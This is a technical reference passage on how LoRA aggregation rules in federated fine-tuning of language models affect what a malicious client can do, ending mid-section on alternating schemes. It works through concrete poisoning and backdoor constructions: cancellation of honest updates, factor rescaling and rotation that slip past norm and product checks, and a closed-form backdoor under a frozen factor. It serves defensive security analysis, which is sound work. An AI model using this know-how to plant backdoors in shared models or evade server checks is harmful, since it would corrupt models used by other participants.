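# How the aggregation of LoRA adapters in federated fine-tuning shapes what malicious clients can do

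## Federated LoRA fine-tuning and the malicious client

Federated fine-tuning lets several parties adapt one language model without pooling their data. Each party, or client (a hospital, a company, a phone), trains on its own machine and sends a server only the resulting change to the model. The server combines the changes and sends the result back to everyone. Few clients can retrain billions of parameters, so they usually train a LoRA adapter, a small add-on made of two thin matrices. The server can combine these pairs of matrices in several sensible ways. Researchers devised these methods mostly to make training more accurate or to save bandwidth, but the choice also affects how much a dishonest client can do to the shared model and whether the server has a chance of detecting it.

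### The adapter

LoRA stands for low-rank adaptation. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed leaving the pretrained weights as they are and training a small correction beside them. Take one weight matrix $W_0$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, which maps an input vector $x$ to the output $W_0x$. Ordinary fine-tuning may change every entry of it. LoRA freezes $W_0$ and adds a second path:

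$$h = W_0x + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BAx$$

The factor $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns and projects the input $x$ onto $r$ directions, producing $r$ numbers. The factor $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns and maps those numbers to the output. The rank $r$ is typically 4 to 64, compared with thousands for the full matrix. The adapter changes the model's behaviour only through the product $BA$, which has the same shape as $W_0$. The constant $\alpha$ sets how strongly the adapter acts, and dividing it by $r$ reduces the need to retune when the rank changes. If all clients use the same $\alpha$ and $r$, the aggregation algebra can omit the scaling factor $\alpha/r$.

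A 4096 by 4096 matrix, the size of the attention matrices in LLaMA-7B, has about 16.8 million entries. At rank 16, $A$ and $B$ have 65,536 entries each, so a client trains and sends only 131,072 numbers, or 0.78% as many, as Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024) calculate in *FLoRA*. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two can be enough for GPT-3, whose matrices have a full rank of up to 12,288. This suggests that a low rank is not much of an obstacle to an attacker, because if a rank-two update is enough to train a model on a legitimate task, it may well be enough to train it on a malicious one.

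Training usually starts with random Gaussian values in $A$ and zeros in $B$, so the product $BA$ is zero and the model is initially identical to the pretrained model. If $G$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $BA$, then the gradient for $B$ is $GA^\top$ and the gradient for $A$ is $B^\top G$. The gradient for $A$ is zero while $B$ is zero, so the first gradient step changes only $B$.

### One federated round

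McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced federated learning along with its standard aggregation rule, federated averaging or FedAvg. Zhang, Vahidian and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Building the Federated GPT*, combined FedAvg with LoRA for instruction tuning, that is, for training a model on examples of instructions and good responses. They named the method FedIT. Their test set-up had ten clients, each with one shard of a public instruction dataset, and some shards lacked whole categories of task. A round goes like this:

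1. The server selects clients and broadcasts the current global $A$ and $B$. The clients already hold the frozen pretrained model.
2. Client $i$ trains the adapter on its own data and arrives at $A_i$ and $B_i$.
3. It uploads both factors.
4. The server aggregates the uploads into a new global adapter, and the next round begins.

In the last step, the server usually gives client $i$ a weight $p_i$ equal to that client's share of all the training examples. The server never sees the examples, so it has to rely on the count each client reports.

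The natural target for aggregation is the weighted sum of the clients' products, $\sum_i p_i B_iA_i$, because the products are what the clients trained. *FedPA-LoRA* (2026) treats the average product as the ideal update but points out that with $N$ clients its rank can reach $Nr$, if the matrix is large enough. Ten clients at rank 16 can produce an aggregate of rank 160, which does not fit into a rank-16 adapter. Aggregation designs therefore have to compromise, and they differ in what they give up.

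- Separate averaging, the rule in FedIT, averages all the $A$ matrices and all the $B$ matrices independently and multiplies the two averages, which also pairs one client's $B$ with another client's $A$.
- A frozen-factor scheme fixes one factor for all clients and averages only the other; in the version of Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Improving LoRA in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning*, called FFA-LoRA, everyone keeps the same random $A$ and trains $B$.
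- Stacking, the rule that Wang and colleagues propose, concatenates the clients' factors into a taller $A$ and a wider $B$ whose product equals the weighted sum exactly.
- Product averaging forms each client's $BA$, averages those, and factorises the result again for the next broadcast.
- Where clients train at different ranks, the server must also reconcile the shapes, for instance by padding the smaller factors with zeros.

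Among the hybrid designs, RoLoRA trains and averages $B$ in one round and $A$ in the next, according to the survey of designs in *Convergence Analysis of Aggregation-Broadcast in LoRA-enabled Distributed Fine-Tuning* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025). FedSA-LoRA trains both factors but shares only $A$. LoRA-FAIR, which *RBLA+* (2026) lists among the current methods, corrects the aggregate and the next round's starting point. The survey classifies FedIT as product averaging, but in the algorithm given in *Communication-Efficient Personalized Adaptation via Federated-Local Model Merging* (2026), FedIT's server averages $B$ and $A$ separately, and Wang and colleagues describe it the same way.

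### The malicious client

A malicious client is a participant that deliberately sends a harmful update. It controls both its training data and the software that trains on them. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) distinguish two levels of attack in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*. In data poisoning, the client runs the normal training procedure on bad examples and sends the resulting factors. In model update poisoning, it writes whatever numbers it likes into $A_i$ and $B_i$. Model update poisoning is more powerful because the client can always choose to send the factors that poisoned data would have produced. The client also reports its own sample count and, in designs that allow different ranks, picks its own rank.

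A malicious client sees the global adapter that the server broadcasts each round, and can compare consecutive versions to work out what the aggregation did in between. The broadcast also contains the other clients' factors if the server stacks adapters rather than averaging them. Theorists often assume a better-informed attacker. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) assumes attackers who know the server's aggregation rule and every other upload, and who can work together. That assumption is right for proving that a defence holds, but generous to the attacker when judging whether an attack is practical.

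*Fake or Compromised?* (Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr, 2024) finds two common assumptions in the literature about the share of malicious clients. Some studies assume that the attacker has hijacked under 1% of real devices, while others assume over 10% fake clients, which are cheap to run in bulk on emulators. Both assumptions come from systems with very many users, whereas in a federation of ten institutions, a single dishonest member already makes up 10% of the clients.

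The attacker may want general damage, which makes the model worse at nearly everything, or a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger the attacker chose. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues give the example of a text model that suggests a particular restaurant after the words "my favorite restaurant is". Any routine test of the model reveals general damage but may miss a backdoor, because the model behaves normally on all other inputs and the server does not know which trigger to try. Researchers measure a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants.

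Plain averaging offers no real resistance to either aim. Blanchard and colleagues prove that if the server computes any weighted sum $\sum_i \lambda_i V_i$ of the clients' vectors, with no weight equal to zero, one client can force the result to be any vector $U$ it wants. It sends

$$V_n = \frac{1}{\lambda_n}\Big(U - \sum_{i<n}\lambda_i V_i\Big),$$

which cancels everyone else's contribution and makes up for its own small weight. This takes knowledge of the other uploads. A cruder version does without it: late in training the honest updates are small, so the attacker can ignore them, compute the change that would turn the global model into its backdoored one, and multiply that change by the inverse of its weight. With thirty equal clients (and a server that applies the average at full strength) the multiplier is 30. If the attacker claims half of all the training examples, a multiplier of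 2 will do.

Both calculations assume that the server adds the clients' vectors. The results differ if the server averages $A$ and $B$ separately and then multiplies the averages.

### What the server can check

A multiplier of 30 makes an upload conspicuously large, and the simplest check is a norm threshold. The server computes the upload's norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) and either rejects anything above a limit $M$ or shrinks it to $M$. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues tested shrinking on a small network that classifies handwritten digits, with thirty clients per round, one of them always an attacker. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates had norms below 2. A limit of 3 stopped the backdoor with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy, but a limit of 5 was too loose to stop it. The method can therefore work on this network, though the margin is fairly narrow and the network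 has little in common with a LoRA adapter.

The server can also measure each upload's distance to the mean of all uploads and flag the far ones, but attackers' uploads affect that mean. Blanchard and colleagues describe a group in which all but one attacker send distant vectors to shift the mean, and the last sends a vector equal to the shifted mean. Cosine similarity compares the directions of uploads rather than their distances. For two uploads $u$ and $v$ it is $u\cdot v/(\lVert u\rVert\lVert v\rVert)$, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular directions and −1 for opposite ones. Scaling an upload by 30 does not change its cosine similarity to other uploads, so this measure complements a norm check but cannot replace one.

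Robust aggregators replace the plain mean. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value across clients for each parameter. The trimmed mean drops the largest and smallest few values for each parameter and averages the rest. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) proves error bounds for both. Krum, proposed by Blanchard and colleagues, selects one whole upload. With $n$ clients, of which up to $f$ are malicious, it scores each upload by the sum of squared distances to its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours and keeps the upload with the lowest score. Its guarantee requires $2f+2<n$, so with ten clients it can tolerate up to three attackers, in which case it scores each upload against its five nearest neighbours.

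An attacker with many fake clients can defeat an aggregation rule that relies on the majority of clients. FoolsGold, introduced by Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (2018), gives less weight to clients whose updates are too similar, measured by cosine similarity between every pair. It assumes that fake clients with a common goal send less diverse updates than honest clients do. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) notes that it also assumes at least one client is honest. A lone attacker has no accomplices sending similar updates, so FoolsGold has little basis for detecting it.

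Spectral signatures were first used to detect poisoned training data. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) reports that backdoored examples leave a trace in the representations a network learns, and that removing the examples with this trace often gets rid of all the poisoned ones. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) explains that the method uses singular value decomposition, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. A federated server has no training examples to inspect, but it can run the same computation on a matrix whose rows are the clients' uploads and look for clients that stand out along the direction of greatest variation.

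All of these methods can penalize an honest client whose data are merely unusual. They also need access to individual uploads, or a protocol that computes the check without revealing them. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the clients' updates, removes that access. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) concludes that under secure aggregation the server provably cannot detect an anomalous submission unless the protocol itself includes the check.

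Most of these checks expect one vector per client, but a LoRA adapter is a pair of matrices. The server could run the check on $A$, on $B$, on both concatenated, or on their product. There is some evidence that the method of inspection matters. *Safe-FedLLM* (2026) reports that traditional statistical defences fail under parameter-efficient fine-tuning, but that a classifier trained on LoRA updates can tell malicious ones from benign ones. It also acknowledges that the classifier may transfer poorly to other models and become less reliable over a long training run.

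The pair is also not unique. For any invertible $r$ by $r$ matrix $R$,

$$(BR)(R^{-1}A) = BA.$$

Refactoring freedom means that infinitely many pairs of factors give the same product. *Beyond Factor Aggregation* (Chen, Liu and Zhu, 2026) calls such pairs gauge-equivalent. In one dimension, the freedom is just rescaling (*FedRot-LoRA*, 2026). For example, changing $B=3$ and $A=4$ to $B=30$ and $A=0.4$ leaves the product at 12, but anyone who measures only $B$ sees a number ten times as large.

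Every aggregation design therefore raises the questions of what one upload can change in the global model and whether the server checks the same quantity that it applies.

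## What one client can change when A and B are averaged separately

In FedIT, Zhang and colleagues average A and B separately, like any other weights, but the product of the two averages is generally not the average of the clients' products. Xia, Jahani-Nezhad and colleagues (2026) call this difference the bilinear mismatch in *SEFORA*. When all clients are honest, the mismatch is an error that may reduce accuracy. It also gives a malicious client a way to change the model other than through the product of its own A and B.

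### The averaging error

With $N$ equally weighted clients, the server computes $\bar B=\frac1N\sum_i B_i$ and $\bar A=\frac1N\sum_i A_i$, and the model receives

$$\bar B\bar A=\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}B_iA_j.$$

*Selective Aggregation for Low-Rank Adaptation in Federated Learning* (2024), the FedSA-LoRA paper, expands this sum term by term. Ten clients produce 100 products. Ten of these are a client's own $B_iA_i$, each with a weight of 1/100 instead of the 1/10 it would have under product averaging. The other 90 are cross terms, in which one client's $B$ is applied to the output of another client's $A$. Gupta, Shanker and Sethi (2026) show in *Amortizing Federated Adaptation* that if the clients have unequal weights $p_i$, a client's own product gets the weight $p_i^2$ and a cross term gets $p_ip_j$.

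Gupta and colleagues call the cross terms "chimeric" because each one multiplies two factors trained on different data, and the product matches no adapter that any client trained. The name makes cross terms sound worse than they are. If all ten clients send the same factors, each of the 90 cross terms equals the correct product, and together they supply 90% of the correct result. Xia and colleagues report that HetLoRA, a method for clients with different ranks, was designed to average the factors on the grounds that forming each client's product first loses information about how the clients relate to one another.

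The error comes from differences between clients, and a short calculation gives its exact size. Take each client's deviation from the two averages, multiply, and average over the clients:

$$\frac1N\sum_i(B_i-\bar B)(A_i-\bar A)=\frac1N\sum_iB_iA_i-\bar B\bar A-\bar B\bar A+\bar B\bar A.$$

Rearranging gives

$$\bar B\bar A=\frac1N\sum_iB_iA_i-\frac1N\sum_i(B_i-\bar B)(A_i-\bar A).$$

The last term is the covariance between the clients' $B$ and $A$ matrices, which is how *Two-Stage Wireless Federated LoRA Fine-Tuning with Sparsified Orthogonal Updates* (Kim and Choi, 2025) describes the error. Separate averaging is exact when the covariance is zero, as it always is if all clients send the same $A$ or the same $B$. In one dimension, the result is too small if clients with a large $B$ also tend to have a large $A$, and too large if they tend to have a small $A$.

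Clients can hold different factors even when they agree on the product, because the same product can be factored in many ways. In an example from *FedRot-LoRA*, one client holds $B=2$ and $A=0.5$ while another holds $B=1.5$ and $A=2/3$. Both products are 1, but the averaged factors, 1.75 and 0.583, multiply to 1.02. This 2% error is probably harmless, but each client chooses how to split its product between the two factors, and the server's result depends on that split.

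### One malicious client among N

Call the malicious client $m$, and let $S_B$ and $S_A$ be the sums of the honest clients' factors. The server then computes

$$\bar B\bar A=\frac{1}{N^2}(S_B+B_m)(S_A+A_m)=\frac{1}{N^2}\big[S_BS_A+B_mA_m+B_mS_A+S_BA_m\big].$$

The honest clients produce $S_BS_A$ on their own. The malicious client adds the other three terms:

- $B_mA_m$ is its own product. Only here does the attacker choose both the inputs that the adapter responds to and the output that it writes. The weight is $1/N^2$, which is $N$ times less than under product averaging.
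- $B_mS_A$ combines the attacker's outputs with the inputs that the honest clients read. $S_A$ is a sum over $N-1$ clients, so relative to an average honest $A$ this term has a weight of $(N-1)/N^2$, or nearly $1/N$.
- $S_BA_m$ does the reverse. The attacker chooses the inputs, and the honest clients' $B$ matrices determine the output. The weight is again $(N-1)/N^2$.

With ten clients, the attacker's own product has weight 0.01 and each of the two cross terms has weight 0.09, so an attacker that keeps its factors at a normal size acts mostly through the cross terms. If it multiplies both factors by $c$, the cross terms grow by $c$ and its own product by $c^2$. When all the factors are otherwise similar in size and direction, its own product outweighs the two cross terms combined only when $c$ exceeds $2(N-1)$, which is 18 for ten clients.

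Separate averaging weakens $B_mA_m$, the term through which a malicious client can most directly tie a backdoor's rare trigger to an output that no honest client trains. FedIT may still be vulnerable to backdoors, because LoRA initialises $A$ with random directions, which respond at least slightly to almost any input, including the trigger. $B_mS_A$ can therefore respond to the trigger too.

The weakening also fades over several rounds, because honest clients start each round from an adapter that already contains the attacker's earlier contribution. Suppose they return the broadcast adapter unchanged while the attacker sends the same pair of factors every time. After $t$ rounds, the attacker's share of each averaged factor is $1-(1-1/N)^t$, and its product's share is the square of that. With ten clients, the product's share rises from 0.01 after one round to 0.42 after ten. Under product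 averaging (with no truncation of the rank), it would rise from 0.10 to 0.65, so the difference between the two methods shrinks from a factor of ten to about one and a half. In practice, honest clients keep training and may undo part of the attacker's work, so these shares only illustrate the mechanism.

An attacker that knows the other uploads can avoid the weakening altogether. The cancellation that Blanchard and colleagues describe for plain averages works on each factor separately. To install the adapter $B^\ast A^\ast$, the attacker sends

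$$B_m=NB^\ast-S_B,\qquad A_m=NA^\ast-S_A,$$

and the two averages come out as exactly $B^\ast$ and $A^\ast$. Late in training, when honest clients barely change the adapter, the attacker can estimate both sums as $N-1$ times the broadcast factors. Product averaging is harder to take over completely in this way. To cancel the honest clients' products, the attacker may need a matrix of rank $(N-1)r$, whereas a client held to the common rank can send a product of rank $r$ at most.

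### Four uploads compared

The following example is this reference's own arithmetic and does not come from the literature. Ten clients train a rank-one adapter, and all of them read the same input direction and write to the same output direction, so an upload $(b,a)$ consists of just two numbers. Nine honest clients send $(1,1)$. The tenth client sends one of four uploads:

| Upload $(b,a)$ of the tenth client | Its own product | Result of separate averaging | Result of product averaging |
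|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| (10, 10) | 100 | 3.61 | 10.9 |
| (10, 0) | 0 | 1.71 | 0.90 |
| (−1, −1) | 1 | 0.64 | 1.00 |

If one of ten clients sends $(10,10)$ and the other nine send $(1,1)$, the averages of A and B are both 1.9, and their product is 3.61. Averaging the clients' products instead gives $(9+100)/10=10.9$. The difference, 7.29, is the covariance of A and B across clients. An attacker that only enlarges both A and B therefore does much less damage under separate averaging.

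The upload $(10,0)$ has a product of zero, so this adapter alone would not change a client's model. Under product averaging, its only effect is that one client in ten contributes nothing. Under separate averaging, its $b$ is multiplied by the honest clients' $a$ values. These cross terms add $10\times9/100=0.90$ to the 0.81 that the honest clients produce among themselves, for a total of 1.71, which makes the global adapter 71% too strong.

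The upload $(-1,-1)$ has the same product as an honest upload, so averaging the products gives the same result for either. When A and B are averaged separately, each of the upload's two cross terms subtracts 0.09 where an honest client's would add 0.09, so the result drops from 1.00 to 0.64.

The example has only one direction, so the attacker can only make the honest adapter stronger or weaker. In a real adapter, $B_m$ can point in output directions that no honest client's update uses. If the attacker uploads such a $B_m$ with $A_m=0$, the model produces output in those directions whenever an input activates the honest clients' $A$ matrices, even though $B_mA_m=0$.

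### Why one kind of check is not enough

Suppose the server rejects any factor or any product with a norm above 3, and also any factor that points in the opposite direction to the honest ones (a cosine similarity of −1). These checks catch different uploads:

| Upload | Norm limit on each factor | Direction check on each factor | Norm limit on the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 10) | caught | passes | caught |
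| (10, 0) | caught | passes | passes |
| (−1, −1) | passes | caught | passes |

A server that inspects only the products misses both of the uploads that act purely through cross terms. It could catch $(10,0)$ here by rejecting unusually small products, because the honest products are all exactly 1. Real clients' products vary more, and the attacker can avoid this check anyway by sending $(10,0.1)$. The product is then 1, like an honest one, but separate averaging gives 1.73. Sending $(100,0.01)$ raises this to 9.82 and still gives a product of 1, so no check on the products can limit the attack.

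A norm limit on each factor bounds the effect. If neither number may exceed 3, the tenth client can raise the result to at most 1.44. But the limit does not catch $(-1,-1)$, and in higher dimensions many uploads are of this kind. For any rotation $R$ of the adapter's $r$ internal directions, replacing $B$ with $BR$ and $A$ with $R^\top A$ changes neither the factors' norms nor their product, so the rotated upload passes every norm limit and product check that the original passes.

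However, one client can do only limited harm with a pure rotation. If ten clients hold the same adapter and one of them rotates its copy by an angle $\theta$, separate averaging multiplies the adapter's strength in the affected directions by $(82+18\cos\theta)/100$. This factor is 0.82 for a quarter turn and 0.64 for a half turn, which matches the earlier result for $(-1,-1)$. The rotation weakens the honest adapter by at most 36% and cannot add anything new to it.

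Rotations by many clients, however, can greatly reduce accuracy. In one experiment, *FedRot-LoRA* had clients apply random rotations before the server averaged their factors. Accuracy on MNLI, a three-label classification task, was 0.318, roughly what guessing would achieve. Without the random rotations, separate averaging scored between 0.67 and 0.87, depending on the number of clients. No client in this experiment was malicious, and the rotations left each client's product unchanged.

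*FedRot-LoRA* does the opposite, having each client rotate its factors towards the previous global adapter before uploading them. A malicious client can skip this step. The server could align the factors instead, since it has both of them and the reference, and the calculation takes little compute at typical ranks. Algebraically, this should undo most harmful rotations, but not $(10,0.1)$, which is a rescaling, or $(10,0)$. The experiments test alignment only as a way to improve accuracy.

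Checking factor norms is also insufficient because two factors of ordinary size can have a harmful product. In *Low Rank Comes with Low Security*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2026) build an attack called Gradient Assembly Poisoning against servers that validate $A$ and $B$ individually but never their product. A server that averages separately has to check the factors, because it averages them, and their product, because the product changes the model.

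### How large the mismatch is among honest clients

An attacker that works through the cross terms can hide more easily if honest clients already produce a large mismatch. Ma, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CFLORA*, show when to expect a small one. Every client starts the round from the same global factors $B$ and $A$ and changes them by $\Delta B_i$ and $\Delta A_i$. Expanded around that starting point, separate averaging and product averaging agree on $BA$ and on every term that contains only one change. They differ only in the final term, which is

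$$\Big(\sum_iw_i\Delta B_i\Big)\Big(\sum_iw_i\Delta A_i\Big)\quad\text{against}\quad\sum_iw_i\,\Delta B_i\Delta A_i,$$

where $w_i$ is the client's weight. If the clients move only slightly, the mismatch is a product of two small changes. The same applies to a malicious client that moves only slightly. In the ten-client example, an upload of $(1.1,1.1)$ gives 1.020 under separate averaging and 1.021 under product averaging, so a patient attacker has almost the same influence under both rules. The large differences in the table come from uploads far from the starting point.

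*FedRot-LoRA* proves that, in general, the norm of the error is at most the spread of the clients' $B$ matrices times the spread of their $A$ matrices, where spread is the root-mean-square distance from the average. A looser bound uses the mean squared distance of the clients' factors from the previous global ones. If no gradient exceeds $G_A$ or $G_B$ in norm, $E$ local steps at learning rate $\eta$ can move the factors by at most $\eta EG_A$ and $\eta EG_B$. The error is therefore at most $\eta^2E^2(G_A^2+G_B^2)$, which grows with the square of the number of local steps.

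Measurements are consistent with the direction of this result. In *Exact Aggregation for Federated and Efficient Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models*, Singhal, Ponkshe and Vepakomma (2024) measured the gap between the product of the averaged matrices and the average of the clients' products in a federation of three clients. After the first aggregation, the gap was larger when clients had trained for ten epochs than for three. It was also larger in the attention layers' query matrices than in their value matrices, and it shrank in deeper layers and over later rounds. They had divided the data at random, so a gap appears even when no client has unusual data. On eight commonsense tasks, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters averaged 83.6% under FedIT and 86.0% when the server added the missing residual to the frozen weights.

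There is less proof that the mismatch grows as the clients' data become more different. Kim and Choi assume this by requiring the expected squared norm of the covariance to be at most a constant $\phi$ times that of the factors, and they define $\phi$ as the degree of difference between the clients' data. Their convergence bound then contains a term that is proportional to $\phi$ and to the rank, and that more rounds do not reduce. Gupta and colleagues mention the link in a remark on their decomposition, and Ma and colleagues use it to motivate their method. The claim is plausible because clients with different data will usually move their factors in different directions, but different movements need not produce a large covariance.

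The accuracy figures in *FedRot-LoRA* do not establish how much the mismatch from averaging $A$ and $B$ separately reduces accuracy. With three clients, FedIT scored 0.868 on MNLI when the data were nearly uniform across clients and 0.866 when they were heavily skewed. Its accuracy fell from 0.866 with three clients to 0.673 with fifty. But FFA-LoRA, which freezes $A$ and so has no mismatch, fell from 0.862 to 0.701 in the same comparison. Most of FedIT's loss must therefore have another cause, perhaps the smaller amount of data per client.

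All of these papers study accuracy among honest clients, and their guarantees do not carry over to an attacker. *FedRot-LoRA* and *Dysco* (2026) both treat the mismatch as a disturbance added in each round and work out how much it can slow training. Their results apply to clients that follow the training procedure, but an attacker that writes its own factors can ignore any limit on gradients. Even an assumption that the server could enforce may not constrain an attacker enough. *FedRot-LoRA* requires the norm of $B_i$ times the norm of $A_i$ to stay below a constant for every client. The uploads $(10,0)$ and $(1{,}000{,}000,\,0)$ both satisfy this for any positive constant, because one factor is zero.

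## What changes when one factor is frozen or never shared

Separate averaging gives a malicious client two factors to edit. FFA-LoRA, the frozen-factor scheme of Sun and colleagues, takes one of them away: every client keeps the same random $A_0$ and uploads only its $B_i$. The model then receives

$$\bar BA_0=\Big(\frac1N\sum_iB_i\Big)A_0=\frac1N\sum_iB_iA_0.$$

When all clients share a frozen $A_0$, averaging their $B$ matrices and multiplying by $A_0$ gives the average of their products, so the aggregation is exact. A malicious client adds $B_mA_0/N$ and has no cross terms to exploit.

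Sun and colleagues measure accuracy among honest clients, with and without differential-privacy noise, as do the papers on the related designs below. Unless noted otherwise, the security conclusions here therefore follow from the algebra, not from attack experiments.

### The server checks what it applies

In the earlier ten-client example, freezing fixes everyone's $a$ at 1. An attacker that sends $b=10$ raises the result to 1.9, compared with 3.61 when it could send $(10,10)$ under separate averaging. If the server limits the size of every upload to 3, the attacker can move the result to between 0.6 and 1.2. Under separate averaging, the same limit on both factors allowed a range of 0.36 to 1.44. The attacker also can no longer hide a large factor behind a small one, as it could with uploads such as $(10,0.1)$.

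With $A_0$ frozen, a client also can no longer refactor its update without changing the product. A random $A_0$ almost certainly has $r$ independent rows, in which case different $B$ matrices always give different products. A client that sends $BR$ instead of $B$ therefore changes the update itself.

If the rows of $A_0$ are also orthonormal (perpendicular to one another and of length 1), then $A_0A_0^\top=I$ and

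$$\|B_iA_0-B_jA_0\|_F^2=\mathrm{tr}\big[(B_i-B_j)A_0A_0^\top(B_i-B_j)^\top\big]=\|B_i-B_j\|_F^2.$$

The distance between two uploads in $\|\cdot\|_F$, the norm that the server's checks use, equals the distance between the updates they stand for, and inner products are preserved too. Norm limits, cosine similarity, Krum and spectral signatures therefore give the same result on the small $B$ matrices as on the full products. The coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean are exceptions because they work entry by entry, so the median of the $B$ matrices, multiplied by $A_0$, is generally not the median of the products.

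FFA-LoRA normally fills the frozen matrix $A_0$ with Gaussian entries, which makes its rows nearly orthonormal up to a common scale. The singular values of a 16 by 4096 standard Gaussian matrix typically lie between about $\sqrt{4096}-\sqrt{16}=60$ and $\sqrt{4096}+\sqrt{16}=68$. Once the server divides out the common scale of 64, distances between $B$ matrices match distances between the products $BA_0$ to within about 6%. Making the rows exactly orthonormal doesn't seem to reduce accuracy. Sun and colleagues tried a random orthogonal $A_0$ on QNLI, where the model judges whether a sentence answers a question, and scored 92.16%, against 91.84% with the usual initialisation. They consider the gap too small for a definitive answer.

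Freezing $A$ may also help satisfy a common assumption in convergence proofs for robust aggregation, that the loss is smooth (its gradient cannot change abruptly). Sun and colleagues prove that if the loss is smooth in the full weights with constant $L$, and the frozen factor $A_0$ satisfies $\|A_0\|\le C$, then the loss is smooth in $B$ with constant $LC^2$. They also give a counterexample showing that no such guarantee holds when both factors are trainable.

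Freezing $A$ at $A_0$ does not make the mean robust. An attacker that knows the other clients' uploads can still cancel them, as under separate averaging, and install any $B^\ast A_0$. The server still needs a norm limit or a robust aggregator, but it can apply either one to $B$ alone.

### Which updates remain possible

Every row of $BA_0$ is a linear combination of the rows of $A_0$. Conversely, if $A_0$ has orthonormal rows, any matrix $M$ whose rows are linear combinations of the rows of $A_0$ can be written as $BA_0$, with $B=MA_0^\top$. A malicious client can therefore inject any update whose row space lies in that of $A_0$, but no other update. The client chooses how $B$ maps the $r$ numbers in $A_0x$ to the adapter's output, but it cannot make the adapter produce different outputs for two inputs with the same $A_0x$.

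This restriction can hurt honest clients. *Robust Federated Finetuning of LLMs via Alternating Optimization of LoRA* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025), which introduces RoLoRA, analyses a rank-one adapter in a linear model with Gaussian inputs. If the task needs the input direction $a^\ast$ and the output vector $b^\ast$, the frozen scheme ends with an expected loss of about $\|b^\ast\|^2\sin^2\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between $a^\ast$ and the frozen direction. The loss is $\|b^\ast\|^2$ before training, so training does not reduce it when the frozen direction is perpendicular to $a^\ast$. In a small network for handwritten digits, where each client held only one or two digits, FFA-LoRA levelled off at around 55% accuracy.

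It would be a mistake to rely on the same restriction to stop a backdoor. Suppose the trigger produces the vector $u$ at some layer, and the attacker wants the adapter to add $y$ to that layer's output. The matrix

$$B=\frac{y\,(A_0u)^\top}{\|A_0u\|^2}$$

does this, because $BA_0u=y$. It fails only if $A_0u=0$, which a random $A_0$ practically never produces. The attacker needs the right response to a few inputs, and it can get that without reproducing any particular full matrix.

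Freezing $A$ at $A_0$ makes the attacker's backdoor less precise. If another input $w$ is perpendicular to $u$ and has the same length, then at rank 16 the projections $A_0u$ and $A_0w$ behave like two random vectors in 16 dimensions, whose cosine similarity is typically about $1/\sqrt{16}=0.25$ in magnitude, with either sign. The backdoor therefore acts on unrelated inputs at roughly a quarter of its strength, whereas an $A$ with a single row along $u$ would map $w$ to zero. This side effect may not expose the backdoor, because an attacker can adjust $B$ to cancel the response in up to 15 other independent directions or spread the backdoor over several layers.

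### The price of a random A

A random $A_0$ also makes the attacker's $B$ larger. With $k=4096$, $r=16$ and orthonormal rows, $A_0$ keeps on average $r/k=1/256$ of an input feature's squared length, or about 1/16 of its length. The $B$ in the formula above therefore has norm $\|y\|/\|A_0u\|$, or about $16\|y\|/\|u\|$. If one row of $A$ pointed along $u$, a norm of $\|y\|/\|u\|$ would be enough.

In *Stochastic Projections and Rank-Aware Learning Rates for Federated LoRA*, Malekmohammadi, Smith and colleagues (2026) find nearly the same ratio in ordinary training. If we ignore the scaling, a gradient step on $B$ changes the product $BA_0$ by $-\eta GA_0^\top A_0$, where $G$ is the gradient for the full matrix. They treat this as full fine-tuning with a randomly disturbed gradient and derive a signal-to-noise ratio of $r/(k+1)$, here 16/4097.

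Honest clients' useful features also shrink to about a sixteenth, so their $B$ matrices must also grow by a factor of about 16. This raises any norm threshold based on honest uploads, so the attacker's larger norm alone does not expose it. In their privacy experiments, Sun and colleagues searched learning rates from 0.1 to 1 for FFA-LoRA and from 0.01 to 0.1 for ordinary LoRA. The higher range is consistent with $B$ having to change more, although other differences in the optimisation could also explain it.

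Freezing $A$ removes an advantage that a malicious client has when clients upload $A$. Such a client can align its $A_m$ with its trigger and use a much smaller $B_m$, which it can't do when all clients share a fixed $A_0$. Honest clients have much of the disadvantage of a frozen $A$ even when they can train it, because ordinary training often leaves $A$ close to its random start, as Malekmohammadi and colleagues note from earlier work.

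A malicious client can recover some of this loss by choosing the trigger after seeing $A_0$. If candidate triggers gave random directions, the best of a thousand would keep about 1/104 of its squared length, which would reduce the factor of 16 to about 10. Real activations are not random directions, so both figures are only a rough guide.

In an appendix, Sun and colleagues test a stricter design with the update $Q_0VP_0$, where clients train only the small $r$ by $r$ matrix $V$ and the random matrices $Q_0$ and $P_0$ stay frozen. Averaging is still exact, and an attacker can choose neither the input nor the output directions. With about 1.57 million trainable parameters each, this design reached 90.46% accuracy on QNLI and FFA-LoRA reached 92.49%.

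### Alternating rounds let the attacker steer

RoLoRA freezes one factor per round, which keeps averaging exact, and alternates which factor it freezes. Within a round, a malicious client $m$ contributes either $B_mA/N$ or $BA_m/N$. The server has the frozen factor, so it can compute exactly what each upload changes.

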